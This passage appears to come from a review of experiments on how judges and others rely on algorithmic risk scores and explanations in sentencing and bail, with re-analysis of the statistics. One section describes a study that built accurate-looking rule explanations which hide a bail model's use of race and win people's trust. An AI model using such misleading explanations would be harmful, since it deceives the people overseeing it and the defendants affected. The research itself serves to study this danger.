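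An irrelevant factor, the order of the files, also affected the absolute length of the sentences. Students who read William's case first gave both men significantly longer sentences than students who read Robert's first. The order did not significantly change the difference between the two men's sentences or the effect of the score on that difference.

Starr concludes that the score probably led at least some students to give risk more weight. The score may instead have changed their estimates of the risk, which Starr did not record. The experiment also put two men with different labels side by side, which made the labels hard to ignore, whereas a judge normally sentences one person at a time.

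An extra paragraph can also remind participants of considerations other than risk. *Nudges for Judges* describes an experiment in which some participants read about the negative consequences of incarceration before sentencing a man for armed robbery in Minnesota. The researchers expected this to shorten the sentences. Starr had no group that read about another aim of punishment, such as proportionality, so it is hard to know whether the score had a particular influence on students or whether they gave more weight to whatever the file had just mentioned.

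The experiment also does not establish over-reliance. The case had no single correct sentence, and a student who believed that prison exists mainly to protect the public had good reason to give William a longer one. Starr argues on separate legal grounds that courts should not lengthen sentences because of poverty, unemployment or a lack of education, which many sentencing instruments count as risk factors. Someone who accepts that argument will consider any reliance on such a score excessive.

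Starr also warns against assuming that judges would act like the students. Real files contain far more than four paragraphs, and experience may make judges less suggestible. But federal judges still tend to follow sentencing guidelines that no longer bind them. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, surveys experiments on whether judges show the same effects found in university students, a question that for risk scores can only be answered by experiments on judges.

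### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one case about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. The researchers wrote the case so that either probation or incarceration would be reasonable.

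The researchers randomly varied the defendant's background and whether the judges' file included risk assessment information. The defendant was either a poor man who had dropped out of high school and worked as a casual construction labourer, or an affluent computer technician with a degree. When the file included risk information, it was the same for both men, with scores that put them at "moderate to high" risk.

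Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the paper at length, gives the share of judges who chose jail or prison:

| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |
| Poor minus affluent | −13.7 points | +16.8 points | 30.5 |

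The risk information multiplied the odds of incarceration by about 1.9 for the poor man and cut them almost in half for the affluent one. The average probability of incarceration across the two men stayed at about 53%.

The key test is the interaction, meaning whether the information affected the two defendants differently. The researchers report that the reversal remained after they controlled for the judges' sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction. If the judges were divided evenly, about 85 read each version, and the 30.5-point difference has a standard error of about 10.7 points. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004).

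The individual comparisons are much less certain. On the same assumption, each change of about 15 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so either could be close to zero. The 13.7-point gap between the two men when no risk information was given could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). The experiment provides good evidence that risk information affected the two defendants differently, but only weak evidence of how much it harmed one or helped the other.

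### From excuse to danger sign

Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that poverty can affect sentencing in two opposite ways. It can reduce blame, because a hard life partly explains the crime, and it can suggest danger, because people associate it with reoffending. Without risk information, judges may have thought mostly about blame, and the technician had little excuse. Risk information turned their attention to reoffending, so the labourer's poverty counted against him.

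On this account, the score mainly affected judges by changing which question they considered. The level of risk it reported mattered less, because judges who simply followed the score would have treated the two men alike.

Ordinary automation bias, the simplest of several other explanations, doesn't fit the results unless the judges started out believing that the technician was more dangerous than the labourer. On this explanation, judges moved their estimates of risk toward the score and otherwise decided as before. Suppose that without a score they put the labourer's risk at 60% and the technician's at 40%, and that a score corresponding to 50% moves them halfway. The estimates become 55% and 45%, so the labourer should have gone to prison less often and the technician more often, but the opposite happened.

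Judges might instead have believed the score only when it matched their expectations, as Fine's participants seemed to do when a neuroscientist rated an arsonist's risk. If so, they would have accepted a fairly high score for the labourer and dismissed it for the technician. This would explain why incarceration rose for the labourer but not why it fell for the technician. The fall could be partly due to chance, though, so this explanation remains possible.

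A third explanation is that the information led judges to consider whether the man could be safely supervised in the community. A technician with a degree may find it easier to keep a job and pay for drug treatment, so a judge could think the two men equally risky and still consider probation more workable for the technician. This would produce the same reversal even if judges did not believe that poor people are more dangerous.

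The judges' assumptions about the score also matter. According to Starr, sentencing instruments often count employment and education. Judges who assumed that this one did, and who treated the labourer's background as a further sign of danger, were counting it twice. If they assumed that it didn't, adjusting upward might have made their predictions more accurate, although many lawyers would object to longer sentences on that basis.

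The researchers' account also depends on judges being more lenient toward a poor defendant when they have no risk information. Evidence from outside the experiment doesn't settle whether they are. Schmidt and Kroska (2022), in *Why Does Occupational Prestige Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, report that some earlier studies found harsher sentences for people in prestigious occupations, while others found the reverse.

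Skeem and colleagues had tentatively predicted that the defendant's class would matter but that risk information would not change its effect, so they devised their explanation after seeing the results. The interaction between class and risk information was the study's central question, not one result picked from many. The explanation for it may still be right, but it needs its own test. Researchers could ask judges to rate blame and risk separately, and give another group a reminder to consider the risk of reoffending without any score. If the reminder alone reversed the gap, the score itself would explain little of the reversal.

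The result is hard to classify by the standards for over-reliance set out earlier. The judges did not defer to the score, and its accuracy cannot be checked because the defendant was invented. If the researchers' explanation is right, the risk information led judges to give less weight to blame. Whether they gave it too little depends on how much the law allows judges to consider risk, and in a survey that the researchers cite, eight in ten judges thought that both risk and blame should be considered. The judges who saw no risk information were not a neutral benchmark either, since they may have punished the technician more for being better off.

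Skeem and colleagues warn that the experiment may overstate the effect. They deliberately chose a borderline case, where a defendant's class is most likely to influence the sentence, and a drug offence, which people may associate with poverty. A fuller file and a real hearing would give judges more to consider. The researchers also don't know whether the result would hold for a low-risk defendant. In that case, the same reminder about risk might reduce incarceration whatever the defendant's class.

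### A risk rating for an adolescent

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, surveyed 170 judges, nearly all American, 139 of whom took part in an experiment. The case concerned Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to a theft of less than $5,000. In one version, he had a history of violence, had missed school, used drugs, lacked secure housing and was a suspected gang member. In the other, he was committed to school, had a steady job, was close to his caregivers and regretted the theft. The charge and his offence history were the same in both.

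Half of the versions stated that someone had used an "empirically supported risk assessment tool" and gave its rating, high or low. The other half mentioned neither. The rating always matched the description, so no judge saw Steve described as troubled but rated low, or described as promising but rated high.

The rating had no significant effect on whether judges chose a restrictive placement (a group home or secure custody) or a non-restrictive one (probation or diversion from court). For programmes, the researchers compared the choice of intensive or residential treatment with the choice of weekly sessions or no treatment.

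| Version of the case | Judges assigned | Restrictive placement | Intensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, with rating | 28 | 56.0% | 96.0% |
| High risk, no rating | 45 | 48.8% | 78.6% |
| Low risk, with rating | 34 | 0% | 12.1% |
| Low risk, no rating | 32 | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Judges also scored, from 0 to 5, how much they agreed with ten statements about Steve, including that he deserved a harsher penalty than other juveniles who had committed similar crimes. The rating had no significant effect on any of these scores, but the description significantly affected six. Agreement that Steve would probably be a lifelong criminal averaged 2.47 for the high-risk version and 0.53 for the low-risk one. The rating's lack of a significant effect is some evidence against double counting, which should have made judges harsher toward the high-risk Steve when they saw the rating.

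According to the paper's abstract, the tool made programme recommendations for the high-risk Steve more intensive and more consistent. The evidence for greater intensity is weak. The percentages exclude judges who didn't answer, and correspond to 24 of 25 judges with the rating and 33 of 42 without it. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers tested whether the rating had different effects in the high-risk and low-risk versions, and got a p-value of 0.062. Neither result reaches the usual 0.05 threshold. Only one judge with the rating and nine without it chose a less intensive programme, so a few different answers would have changed the result.

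The published effect sizes make the difference look more precise than it is. Jonnson and Viljoen report separate "odds ratios" for judges with the tool (24.0) and without it (6.6), but an odds ratio should compare the two groups. The 24.0 is the odds within the group with the tool, 24 judges to 1. The odds in the group without it are 33 to 9, or 3.7, so the 6.6 seems to be an error. The odds ratio for the tool's effect is 24 divided by 3.7, or about 6.5, and it depends heavily on the one judge in the 24-to-1 split. For placement, the odds ratio is about 1.3.

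The evidence that the rating made recommendations more consistent is stronger. The standard deviation of programme recommendations for the high-risk Steve was 0.50 with the rating and 0.76 without it (p = 0.009). This result isn't entirely separate from the first, because answers have little room to vary when nearly everyone recommends an intensive programme. The researchers' test also compares spread relative to the average, so a group with a higher average would look more consistent even if its answers were just as spread out.

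Greater agreement among judges is a benefit if similar offenders should get similar treatment and the programme suits the offender. It does not necessarily mean that the judges are relying too much on the rating. The experiment did not measure whether the programme suited the offender.

The study's other main weakness is its sample. Jonnson and Viljoen invited 2,450 members of two judges' associations, and 9.2% responded. Only 170 (6.9%) answered enough questions to be included, and 64 of them worked in Michigan. Judges with an interest in risk tools may have been more likely to answer. In the survey, 81% approved of using tools at sentencing, but only 12% thought the results should get substantial emphasis in placement decisions. About half said tools should count for less than clinical opinion, and 8% said they should count for more. Judges who act on these views are unlikely to be swayed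 much by a one-word rating.

The survey may also have weakened the contrast between the groups. Judges had answered questions about risk tools before reading about Steve, so some of those who saw no rating may have assumed that an assessor had used a tool anyway.

### Why the two experiments on judges seem to disagree

Risk information changed incarceration by 15 points in one experiment and had no significant effect on placement in the other. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the small number of judges in the second experiment. For the high-risk Steve, 14 of 25 judges who saw the rating chose a restrictive placement, compared with 21 of 43 who did not. That is a 7-point rise, but the margin of error allows for anything from a 17-point fall to a 32-point rise. If the true effect were 15 points, an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it reliably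 would take about 175 judges in each group.

The low-risk version couldn't have shown a fall in restrictive placements, even with many more judges, because almost nobody wanted to send Steve in that version to a group home or custody, with or without a rating.

The two experiments' average results also agree more closely than their main findings. Skeem and colleagues found a large effect only because they compared a poor defendant with an affluent one. If they had combined the two, they would have reported that risk information left the incarceration rate at about 53%. Jonnson and Viljoen didn't vary the defendant's class separately from his risk, so their results could not have shown an effect that ran in opposite directions for different classes. Their high-risk defendant, Steve, has insecure housing and criminal caregivers, so he resembles Skeem and colleagues' labourer more than their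 technician. If he is compared with the labourer, Skeem and colleagues' results predict a rise of about 15 points, which is well within Jonnson and Viljoen's margin of error.

Differences between the cases may explain some of the remaining difference in results. The technician and the labourer were adults facing jail or prison for a drug offence, while Steve was an adolescent thief. Judges who sentence juveniles may treat a high rating as a reason for more help instead of more custody. The result for programmes gives this explanation limited support. The judges in the survey also slightly agreed that courts should be more cautious when using risk tools with juveniles.

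The ratings also differed in how much information they added. Steve's rating repeated what was already obvious from the description. The drug defendants' score may have been more informative, because neither man's job or education showed how risky he was. A judge who learns nothing from a rating has no reason to change a sentence, so an unchanged sentence is not evidence that the judge resists risk scores or uses them properly.

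### What court staff thought the labels meant

Neither experiment measured how likely the judges thought a new crime was. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked participants for both this estimate and a decision. The 309 participants worked in American juvenile courts, but most were probation officers, who recommend sanctions to the judge. Only 15%, or about 47 people, were judges or magistrates.

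Participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers varied his race and his risk label, which was low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime. They then learned more about his background and read that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation. Finally, they said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend doing so.

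The label had a large effect on perceived risk. On average, participants put Michael's chance of reoffending at 17% when he was labeled low risk, 37% when moderate and 51% when high. A very high label added only a few more percentage points. Participants interpreted the same label very differently. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 50% when he was labeled low risk. When he was labeled high risk, some thought he had no chance of reoffending, while others put the chance above 80%.

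Yet the label had little effect on what they would do. In the researchers' statistical model, each step up in the label raised the estimated risk by 18.5 percentage points, and each extra point of estimated risk went with a 0.19-point increase in the stated likelihood of revoking probation. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 3.5 points per step. The remaining, direct effect of the label was −1.5 points, which could easily be zero. Together they come to about two points per step. (The paper's table of results lists −1.5 as the total, but that is the direct effect again.)

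The model doesn't prove that higher estimates caused stricter decisions, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but not the estimates. Someone pessimistic about young offenders may both expect more crime and favour stricter sanctions. The task also left little room for the label to affect decisions. On average, participants put the chance of revoking probation at 10.5%, and most preferred drug or mental health treatment, a warning or more testing. A risk label might have more effect after a serious offence.

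Participants seem to have considered the facts of the case rather than simply copying the label. In a separate question, they estimated the chance of a new crime for an unspecified youth with a given label, and their answers averaged 61% for high and 73% for very high. Their estimates for Michael were lower, at about 51% and 54%, probably because he was a first-time arrestee with a fairly minor charge. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two questions differed in wording and came at different points in the survey.

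McPhee and colleagues also had to exclude many participants. Of 533 people, 221 failed at least one attention check, and 123 misreported or skipped the question about Michael's risk level. Some readers in a busy court will also miss or forget the label, so an analysis limited to people who remembered it probably overstates its average influence. People who read the very high label failed the question about it more often than others did, and such uneven exclusions weaken the random assignment. Jonnson and Viljoen dropped 31 of their 170 judges for similar reasons, which may help explain why one of their groups had 28 judges and another 45.

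Participants estimated a higher chance that Michael would commit a new crime when he was described as white (41%) than when he was described as Black (36%). This difference is hard to interpret because participants who read about a Black youth were significantly more likely to fail the question about his race and be excluded from the analysis.

### Whether judges give the score more weight than the facts

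None of these experiments varied the score and the legally relevant facts independently, so they cannot show whether judges give a score more weight than, for example, a criminal record. No other published experiment on judges appears to have varied them independently either.

| Experiment | How the score varied | How the facts varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr | Present or absent | Two fixed cases | Each man with the other's score |
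| Skeem and colleagues | Present or absent, always the same | Poor or affluent | A second score level and a different record or offence |
| Jonnson and Viljoen | Present or absent, always matching the facts | Few or many risk factors | Ratings that contradict the facts |
| McPhee and colleagues | Four levels, never absent | Race only | A different record or offence |

Jonnson and Viljoen come closest to testing for over-reliance. Changing the description of Steve changed the share of judges who chose a restrictive placement by about 50 percentage points, while adding a rating changed it by 7 points at most. This doesn't show that facts outweigh scores, because no judge saw a rating that conflicted with the description. Researchers could test this by adding two versions, one with a troubled Steve rated low and one with a promising Steve rated high. If judges sent the promising Steve to custody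 because of a high rating, that would be much stronger evidence of over-reliance than anything in the existing studies. Researchers would have to give a believable reason for the mismatch, though, or judges might conclude that someone had made a mistake.

Other research on judges has asked different questions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) is about how judges react to explanations of the Public Safety Assessment. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed legal professionals, but their sample included too few judges to analyse separately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. But the laboratory experiments they discuss on how people use algorithmic advice tested lay people, so their conclusion about judges rests on court data.

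Experiments outside the United States have mostly involved decision-makers other than judges. *Justice at Risk?* reports three Belgian and Dutch experiments on whether information about a defendant's risk of reoffending influences decisions about guilt, which it should not. Participants saw a low rating, a high rating or no rating. This design is better than comparing a score with no score, because it can separate the effect of mentioning risk from the effect of whether the rating is low or high. However, the participants were students and members of the public, while professional judges decide most criminal cases in both countries.

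The registration for *Algorithms and Legal Decisions* describes a larger experiment, scheduled for 2025, in which Czech public prosecutors recommend sentences in two hypothetical theft cases, with or without a score for the defendant's likelihood of reoffending. It also examines whether prosecutors respond differently when the score is public. A prosecutor who departs from a public score may have to justify the decision to others, a pressure judges did not face when they answered anonymous surveys about invented defendants.

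## Explaining how the score was reached

Courts could try to prevent over-reliance by making risk scores more transparent. Transparency can mean three things:

- publishing the tool's formula
- showing which facts drove a particular defendant's score
- stating how accurate the tool is

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, similarly distinguishes information about one prediction from information about the model behind it. A court can provide one kind of transparency without the others. For example, a judge may know the points table of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) but not how often people with a score of 5 reoffend.

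Each kind could either lower or raise reliance.

| What the judge learns | Why reliance might fall | Why reliance might rise |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | The judge may object to a factor, or notice that the score repeats facts already in the file | An official points table looks objective |
| What drove this score | The judge may spot a wrong entry, or know something that makes one factor less important | A plausible list of reasons can make a wrong score convincing |
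| The tool's accuracy | The judge may have assumed it was higher | The judge may have assumed it was lower |

Lay people often give a good score too little weight, so lower reliance isn't always an improvement. The harder task is to reject wrong scores while following the others. Telling people how accurate the scores are overall can't help much with this, because that information is the same for every defendant.

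Details about how an individual score was reached can help a judge catch errors. Suppose staff overlook the missed court date of the 21-year-old in the earlier car-theft example, so the points for failure to appear drop from 4 to 2. The judge can't detect this from the final score alone, but if the judge also sees the entry "no missed court date in the past two years", they can compare it with what the prosecutor says.

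Telling people how accurate an algorithm is may have little effect on how much they rely on it overall. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite earlier experiments in which people relied on algorithms that researchers had described as inaccurate, and trusted supposedly accurate ones that gave random answers.

### Six ways of presenting a bail score

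Green and Chen's experiment compared several ways of presenting a score. In the pretrial task, 1,156 lay participants each read profiles of 40 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested. Another group of 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, under the same reward rule as in the researchers' other 2019 experiment.

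| Version | What participants saw | Average reward, pretrial task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 |
| Plain score | The profile and the tool's percentage | 0.774 |
| Default | The tool's percentage, already filled in as the answer | No clear difference from the plain score |
| Update | The profile, then the score after a first prediction | 0.782 |
| Explanation | The score, with lists of the facts that had raised or lowered it | No clear difference from the plain score |
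| Feedback | The score, then what the defendant actually did | 0.751 |
| The tool alone | – | 0.803 |

Predictions were not clearly more accurate with the explanation than with the plain score. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 0.008 between the plain score and the update version, so any benefit from the explanation was probably small.

Even that difference (p = 0.041) is less certain than it looks, because the test seems to treat about 15,000 predictions as independent, although each participant made 40 of them. The differences between versions are also small compared with how poorly everyone did. About 32% of the 300 defendants violated the terms of their release, so someone who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.78, as much as participants in the update version.

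Feedback was the only version that removed nearly all the benefit of the score. This kind of transparency lowered reliance and made predictions worse. On the first prediction, 43% of participants gave exactly the tool's figure, compared with an average of 26% on later ones. After learning the outcome of the first case, many began to predict 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess the outcome instead of estimating a risk.

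In the loans task, the update version again did best. The feedback version again did worst among the versions with a score, but in this task it still beat the baseline.

### Knowing when to trust the score

Green and Chen also tested whether participants could judge the tool's accuracy. Each participant saw a different selection of 40 cases, so the tool's accuracy varied between participants. Participants for whom the tool was more accurate did not rate it higher in any version, and in the update version they tended to rate it lower.

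Most participants could not have passed this test because they never learned the outcomes. The feedback version is more informative because its participants saw what every defendant did. Their ratings still had no significant relationship to the tool's accuracy.

A separate test found that participants in the pretrial task did not rely more on the score in cases where it performed better. In the plain score, explanation and feedback versions, they relied on it less in those cases. There was no clear relationship in the default and update versions.

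This result doesn't establish that participants overlooked signs of a bad score. The researchers measured performance by comparing each score with the defendant's later behaviour. A score of 30% was rated 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not, and nothing in the profile revealed which would happen. The profile contained the five facts the tool had already used, plus race and gender. A participant who used every score sensibly could therefore have shown no relationship.

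The negative relationship may come from very low risk scores. If a tool's percentages are accurate, a risk score of 10% earns 0.91 on average and one of 50% earns 0.75. Participants who hesitated to go as low as 10% would then seem to rely least on the tool where it performed best. Being consistently reluctant to call anyone safe would be a real mistake, but a different one from being unable to recognise errors.

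With the explanation, participants in the loans task relied more on better predictions than on worse ones, as they should (p = 0.006). This was the only such result among ten tests, one for each of five versions in two tasks. If explanations had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about 6% of the time. This is at most a hint that explanations helped people choose which scores to follow, and it comes from the loans task.

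Green and Chen conclude that human oversight is a weak safeguard, and they criticise the Wisconsin Supreme Court for relying on it in *Loomis*. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who have no information beyond what the tool uses are unlikely to correct it, even when given a list of the reasons for its score.

### Racial differences under each version

When the plain score was higher than the average unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a wider gap than in the researchers' other 2019 experiment. The influence was greater for Black defendants in every version, although the difference was not statistically significant in the explanation or default versions. The difference was smallest in the update version, at 0.07.

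These influence figures are unstable because the divisor, the distance between the score and the unaided prediction, can be as little as five percentage points. The update version also used each person's own first answer as the starting point, while the others used the baseline group's average, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

A simpler measure is how far final predictions were above or below the score. With the plain score, predictions relative to the score were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This gap was 0.6 points in the update version and 4.1 with feedback. It remained highly significant with the explanation.

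Green and Chen hoped the explanation would stop participants from counting facts twice by showing them which ones the tool had already used. Black defendants in the sample averaged 4.6 past arrests and white defendants 2.2, so counting arrests twice would by itself produce a racial gap. The gap persisted, which suggests that the explanation didn't stop double counting, though the researchers did not test for it directly.

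This evidence comes only from the pretrial task. The 2020 summary by Green and Chen also mentions loans, but the loan data didn't include applicants' race.

### Judges and hypothetical defendants

Lay participants might fail to use an explanation because they know little about bail. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yaniv Yacoby, Ben Green and two colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges who already used the PSA. They tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to differ for the result to change. An example for the 21-year-old accused of car theft would be that the new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4 if the defendant were 23.

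In mathematical terms, a counterfactual explanation is the solution to a search problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x stands for the defendant's actual facts, x′ for an altered version of them, and d for the distance between the two. f is the tool, and y′ is a different result. The solution is the smallest change in the facts that produces that result. With only nine factors, the researchers could check every combination. They kept those that changed one factor and led to a stricter or more lenient recommendation.

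An explanation of the score could help a judge see how easily a recommendation could change. If one more missed court date would change it from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, the judge might trust it less.

The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench. In interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones from Iowa. For each case, they saw the charge, the defendant's record, the scores and a recommendation, then made a decision. They could change it after seeing the counterfactuals. They completed an average of 4.4 cases each.

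The study had two rounds, each with four judges from a different state. In the first, judges received a short written tutorial and answered questions to check their understanding, but the researchers did not suggest how to use the explanations. All four judges misread them, so the researchers added a live presentation to the second round. The presentation gave examples of how to use the explanations, such as adjusting a recommendation that depended on whether a defendant was 22 or 23. Nearly all the judges in that round could explain in their own words what a counterfactual was.

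In both rounds, judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real changes to the defendant's record. One judge wanted to know "what the actual pending charge was" when the explanation mentioned a charge that did not exist. Another saw some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and others that would make it more lenient, and could not work out which had happened.

Once the judges understood that nothing had changed, they ignored the explanations. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said the explanation had only made them more confident in their original decision.

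Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training caused the difficulty. Lawyers often reason about hypothetical events, but they usually ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a victim would still have been injured if the defendant had been more careful. The explanations instead changed a defendant's fixed history to show how the tool worked, and a judge can take that as being asked to decide someone else's case.

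A simpler explanation also fits the interviews. Several judges said they paid more attention to the charge and the record than to the scores, and one said they never looked at the PSA's recommendations when deciding in court. A judge who decides that way has little use for information about how sensitive a recommendation is. This explanation can't account for every judge, because others described following the tool. One deferred to very high and very low scores, and another followed it for consistency when it differed only slightly from their own view.

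A third judge believed the court had asked judges to follow the recommendations so that researchers could assess the tool. One of the study's authors, who had attended the training, remembered a weaker message: judges kept their discretion, but nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

One judge did see a use for the explanations. This judge would question the underlying mathematics if a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, and might use a counterfactual to discount an old missed court date for a defendant who had since gone through treatment. Explanations are supposed to produce this kind of selective reliance, but the judge was speaking hypothetically.

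The interviews provide no evidence that counterfactuals helped judges reject wrong scores or made them more willing to follow scores in general. The researchers planted no errors for the judges to find, and the invented defendants had no outcomes to check decisions against. The study included only eight judges and one way of displaying the explanations, so it can't establish how common the misreading would be. But all eight made the same mistake, and in court it could lead a judge to detain someone for a conviction they don't have.

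### Explanations and wrong predictions

To find out whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions, researchers need cases with known outcomes and a group that sees the predictions without explanations. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had both. Their 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a model's prediction and then answered again, for 32 cases each. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one of four types:

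- how important each fact was to the model
- how much each fact had pushed this prediction up or down
- similar past cases
- counterfactuals

The researchers defined overtrust as following a wrong prediction and undertrust as rejecting a correct one. They also tested whether people understood the model and could recognise when its predictions were uncertain.

The explanations worked differently for reoffending than in a second task about forest cover, a subject most people felt they knew less about. According to the abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?*, showing how much each fact had contributed met more of the researchers' goals for reoffending than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's accuracy. The study provides the most favourable evidence for explaining individual risk scores. However, the explanation in Green and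 Chen's bail experiment was also a list of facts that had raised or lowered the score, and it brought no clear benefit.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people would learn more from an explanation they could experiment with. They ran two recidivism experiments with 1,296 online participants each, one using Justice Department records of released defendants and the other using the Broward County data. Some participants saw a "static" explanation, which coloured each fact according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Others could also use sliders and buttons to change the defendant's age, record or race and see how the prediction changed.

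No type of explanation significantly changed accuracy in either experiment. Participants who saw no predictions did about as well as those who saw predictions with explanations.

Participants who saw the model's predictions agreed with its mistakes more often than those who didn't see them. Their accuracy was about the same, so they must also have agreed more often with its correct predictions. They became more willing to follow the model in general, but no better at judging when to follow it. The interactive version did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with the static one.

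Every group that saw predictions while judging the test cases also saw explanations, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The predictions alone might have produced the extra agreement.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on defendants unlike those in the training data. They trained the models only on people aged at least 25 or 26, then included younger defendants in the test. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. In the Justice Department data, participants were less likely to agree with wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones. The same pattern appeared among participants who never saw the predictions, so it is not evidence of successful oversight. People and the model made fewer of the same mistakes about young defendants.

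Interviews before the main experiments show how an explanation can lead people to reject a prediction for a bad reason. The model had learned that defendants charged with violent offences were less likely to violate the terms of their release. One person thought the opposite should be true. Another disagreed with a prediction because the model treated a drug charge as a sign of risk, and they considered the offence minor. Both objections were reasonable guesses about human behaviour, but the model had learned these patterns from real outcomes.

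People who used the interactive version felt better informed and were more likely to call the assistance useful, even though it had not improved their predictions. In the Broward County experiment, they were also more likely to name race and sex among the facts that had most influenced them. The researchers worry that interaction reinforced existing biases. The controls may have contributed, because they let people change a defendant's race and see what happened.

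### Recent studies and reviews

In the most recent experiment with a legal task, a 2026 parole study by Daish and colleagues, the advice was right exactly half the time. In one version, a chart showed how biased the system supposedly was against Black or white candidates and which facts contributed to the bias. Participants agreed with the advice in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305).

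The chart could not have helped participants find the wrong recommendations, because the researchers generated its contents at random. It also lowered participants' usability ratings for the system from 73 to 65 out of 100, and they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time.

Daish and colleagues do report one improvement in accuracy. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without advice to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. But the 45% is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates reoffended and participants made the right decision 60% of the time, so at least 55% of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% probably results from averaging across people who made only eight decisions each, some of whom may have denied parole to almost nobody. The longer tasks would reduce that problem even if the chart had no effect.

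Research outside the courts gives similar reasons for caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on product reviews and law-school admission questions. Yacoby and colleagues cite that work as evidence that explanations can increase trust in recommendations, even wrong ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from different tasks and found that explanations had no effect on performance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer systematic review. Neither is specifically about legal decisions, and an average across tasks can hide both benefits and harms. The meta-analysis also measures performance, which can stay the same even if people follow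 more of both the good and the bad advice.

### Accurate explanations that mislead

An explanation can also increase trust by leaving out what people would object to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to produce such explanations for a bail tool. They first asked 47 law students which facts a tool should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and favored past jail terms and missed court dates most.

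The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that approximated the model's predictions, and presented these as explanations. Each of 41 students saw either the real model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions past jail and missed court | Would trust the model |
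|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations were accurate by the usual technical measure, fidelity, because their rules gave the same answer as the model between 97.3% and 98.9% of the time. Because facts about people are correlated, an explanation can match a model's answers while giving different reasons for them. Suppose that in one county every Black defendant rents a home and every white defendant owns one. A model that labels defendants risky if they are Black would give the same answers as the rule "renters are risky." The rule would have perfect fidelity but conceal that the model uses race.

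Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be chance. The students did not decide any cases, so the experiment measured their trust in a tool and doesn't show whether they would have followed wrong scores more often. It found that people can judge a tool by whether its stated reasons look acceptable, even after a warning that the explanation describes only correlations.

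Six other students could question the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that interaction can help when people use it to look for a specific fault.

Explanations are most likely to mislead when the model is secret or very complicated, because users then have to rely on someone's simplified account of it. The PSA's published points table is the model, so anyone can check that it doesn't use race. But the table can't show how closely the facts it does use, such as past convictions and missed court dates, correlate with race.

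## Warnings, deciding before seeing the score, and human review

Besides explaining the score, courts can discourage over-reliance by warning judges about the tool's limits, asking them to record a provisional decision before they see the score, or leaving the final decision to a human and trusting that person to catch mistakes. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court combined warnings with human judgment.

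### The challenge to a secret formula

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, his presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them as a sentencing factor anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

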